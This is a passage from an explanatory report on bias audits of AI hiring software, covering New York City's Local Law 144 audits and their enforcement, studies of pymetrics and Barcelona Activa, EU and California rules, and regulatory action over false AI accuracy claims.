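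Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real records, and the source was unclear in the rest. At least one auditor produced the test data with a random number generator. Random scores tend to give every group an impact ratio close to 1, whatever the software does to real people.

Even when an employer posts an audit based on real records, few or none of them may come from its own applicants, because the law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same product. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of HireVue tools, and many of the results were identical, probably because they came from the same analyses.

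The largest problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If the software selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate must lie between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

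Both limits assume that all the unidentified applicants belong to the group. The lower limit also assumes that the software rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. In the earlier example, suppose 50 more people applied without giving their sex. The women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40 / 150 to 90 / 150, or 27% to 60%. The men's rate is 50%, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

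Where audits disclosed the number of unidentified applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. This is a worst case because the unidentified applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the identified ones, the share fell to 28%.

An impact ratio can't be above 1 if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, partly because the law lets them leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

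### How the city checks

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective".

The department relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received two in that period. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of them never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. More basically, if an employer posts neither an audit nor a notice, applicants cannot know there is anything to complain about.

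The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff then examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies posted the results. Several may belong to one company, so fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law.

The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so both reviews left out employers that had published none, much as Roseville's count of licence plate alerts left out the cars its cameras missed. The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly checked the employers without published audits, where that evidence would be.

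The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to find violations without relying on complaints. Timko and Schmidt still expect firmer enforcement, but they work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from it.

There are better reasons to expect a change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Tougher enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still measure only impact ratios.

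### One vendor, 1,746 jobs

A much larger set of hiring data shows what pooling can hide. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained about 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, the candidate-screening company whose code a Northeastern University team audited in 2020. About 3.4 million people submitted these applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

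Applicants to these employers play a set of online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then scores each applicant and recommends those who score above 0.5, which is about 58% of applicants on average. Employers usually reject the rest without human review.

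When the researchers pooled all the applications, the software had recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Pymetrics had reported similar results. But nobody applies to all 1,746 positions at once, and the federal guidelines apply to each job separately.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate / higher rate |
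|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, in opposite directions, and the pooled figure is perfect.

The researchers repeated the test for each position. They counted a position as having an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. By that standard, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. If the software had recommended both groups at these positions as often as the most favoured group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

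Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions where the software discriminated against them. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 31%. The paper's wording is also more cautious than "discriminated", because a low impact ratio does not prove illegal discrimination.

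The Northeastern audit had inspected seven of the company's models and found that pymetrics constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Both findings can be true, because a model can satisfy that constraint on the data used to build it and violate it when different people apply. The seven models may also have been among those that caused no problem later.

The data also made it possible to check whether the same people were rejected everywhere they applied, which an audit of a single employer cannot do. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software rejected 4% for all ten. If each decision had been independent, with the average 42% chance of rejection, the figure would have been about 1 in 6,000. This comparison is rough because some positions rejected far more people than average, but the actual rate was also clearly higher than the researchers' own baseline, which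 accounts for those differences. One reason for the repeated rejections is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor session can hurt many applications.

About 60% of applicants hadn't stated their race. The researchers also had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so the study, like the city's audits, counts who got through but can't identify wrong rejections. Its advantages are that it reports results for each job separately and that pymetrics could not veto the findings. Bommasani and colleagues worry that other vendors will now be less willing to share data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access.

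### Following candidates through a job agency

Software is often only one step in hiring. At Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, an analyst turns an employer's vacancy into search terms, enters them into TalentClue, a commercial platform, reads the resulting profiles and writes a shortlist for the employer. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

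Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, equivalent to an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant, though the shortlists were less even.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
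| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time work but worse for the better jobs. No candidates aged 55 and over appeared in the data, though this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may not have reached them, or someone may have removed their records.

The data behind these ratios also have gaps. They don't include skills or work experience, so some of the difference may reflect qualifications. Candidates with more education, among whom women were over-represented, were less likely to be shortlisted. A quarter of the records don't include the candidate's gender. The hiring ratio is probably the least reliable, because the agency doesn't systematically collect data on what employers do with its shortlists.

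Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit under Local Law 144 would have cleared this system. That would be true if the auditor compared only registrations with hires, but the New York law requires auditors to measure the software's own selections. Nobody could have calculated those in Barcelona, because the agency keeps no record of the profiles that TalentClue's searches leave out. The agency also doesn't record when analysts use the platform's sex and age filters. The audit therefore can't show whether the gaps came from the software, the analysts or the mix of candidates.

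The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also changed over time, from about 6.5 percentage points in men's favor in 2017 to less than 1.3 points in 2022. Galdón-Clavell, whose company Eticas sells audits, concludes that employers need continuous monitoring. At the least, a single audit in 2017 would have been badly out of date by 2022.

### Logging and monitoring in the EU, and California's rules

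The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring evidence about outcomes. It classes hiring software as high-risk, so the software will have to log events automatically. Under Article 72, the provider will also have to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the software is in use. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment agreed in May 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027.

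The provider is mainly responsible for monitoring, but most of the data on shortlists and hires belong to the employer. The Act describes the purposes of the logs but doesn't list what a hiring tool must record, so a provider could comply without keeping the profiles that a search excluded. The minimum period for keeping logs is six months, which is too short for an audit that waits to see how new employees perform. Providers of hiring software can also assess their own compliance without an outside auditor.

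California civil rights regulations that took effect in October 2025 require employers to keep the data from automated hiring decisions for four years, so the records will still exist when someone files a claim. The regulations don't require an audit, but employers have a reason to test for bias because evidence of testing, or the lack of it, can count in a discrimination case.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with auditors. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would take reports of misconduct from the public. SB 813, in its original form, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get some protection from lawsuits. This protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for a lenient certifier, as factories in Gujarat could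 when they chose their own auditors.

### Penalties for false accuracy claims

Regulators can also check the figures that companies volunteer. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces paid no fine and denied wrongdoing, but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it advertises.

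To support its claim of a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. The result would also depend on the definition of "severe". In the audit of AI scribes, for example, a change of instructions raised the error rate from 28% to 97%.

Besides the Workado case, the Federal Trade Commission brought two similar complaints in late 2024. It alleged that IntelliVision had no adequate evidence for its claim that its face recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. It also alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well its AI security scanners find weapons, and that the scanners had missed some in schools. Evolv's settlement let certain schools cancel their contracts.

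These cases are the nearest thing in US law to a penalty for a bad outcome audit, but they penalize companies for what they claim about accuracy, not for the mistakes their products make. A company that advertises no accuracy figure has nothing to retract, however often its product is wrong. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a figure, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy.

### False assurance or imperfect disclosure

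Critics call it "audit washing" when a weak audit makes a product look safe. Local Law 144 has produced clear examples. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

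For *Code & conduct*, Groves (2024) interviewed auditors and other experts and concluded that the law had failed to reduce unfair hiring. But some of them told her that it had given auditors a standard test and pushed a few companies to adopt wider safeguards. One described the law as a flawed first attempt that would make later ones better.

There is little evidence of benefit, and it comes mostly from interviews with people who earn their living from audits. None of these studies measured whether applicants fared better after the law took effect. The best argument for requiring disclosure, even when it is imperfect, is that outsiders can find the flaws. Gerchick and colleagues could detect the random numbers and the missing applicants only because employers had to publish something, and more than half of the audits contained at least one unflattering ratio.

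A researcher reading an audit summary can work out what an impact ratio leaves out, but an applicant who reads "passed" will reasonably think that someone checked whether the software makes good decisions. The word "passed" does more harm than the numbers, and a city could ban it from summaries without collecting any new data. The city could also require each summary to state how much of the data came from the employer's own applicants, and that the audit did not test whether the software chose the right people.

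Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the city before they use a tool, and that the city publish all the audits in one place. The register would work better if it also covered employers that consider themselves exempt. If these employers briefly stated which software they use and why the law doesn't apply, the city could check whether they are exempt and see how many employers the 5% should be compared with.
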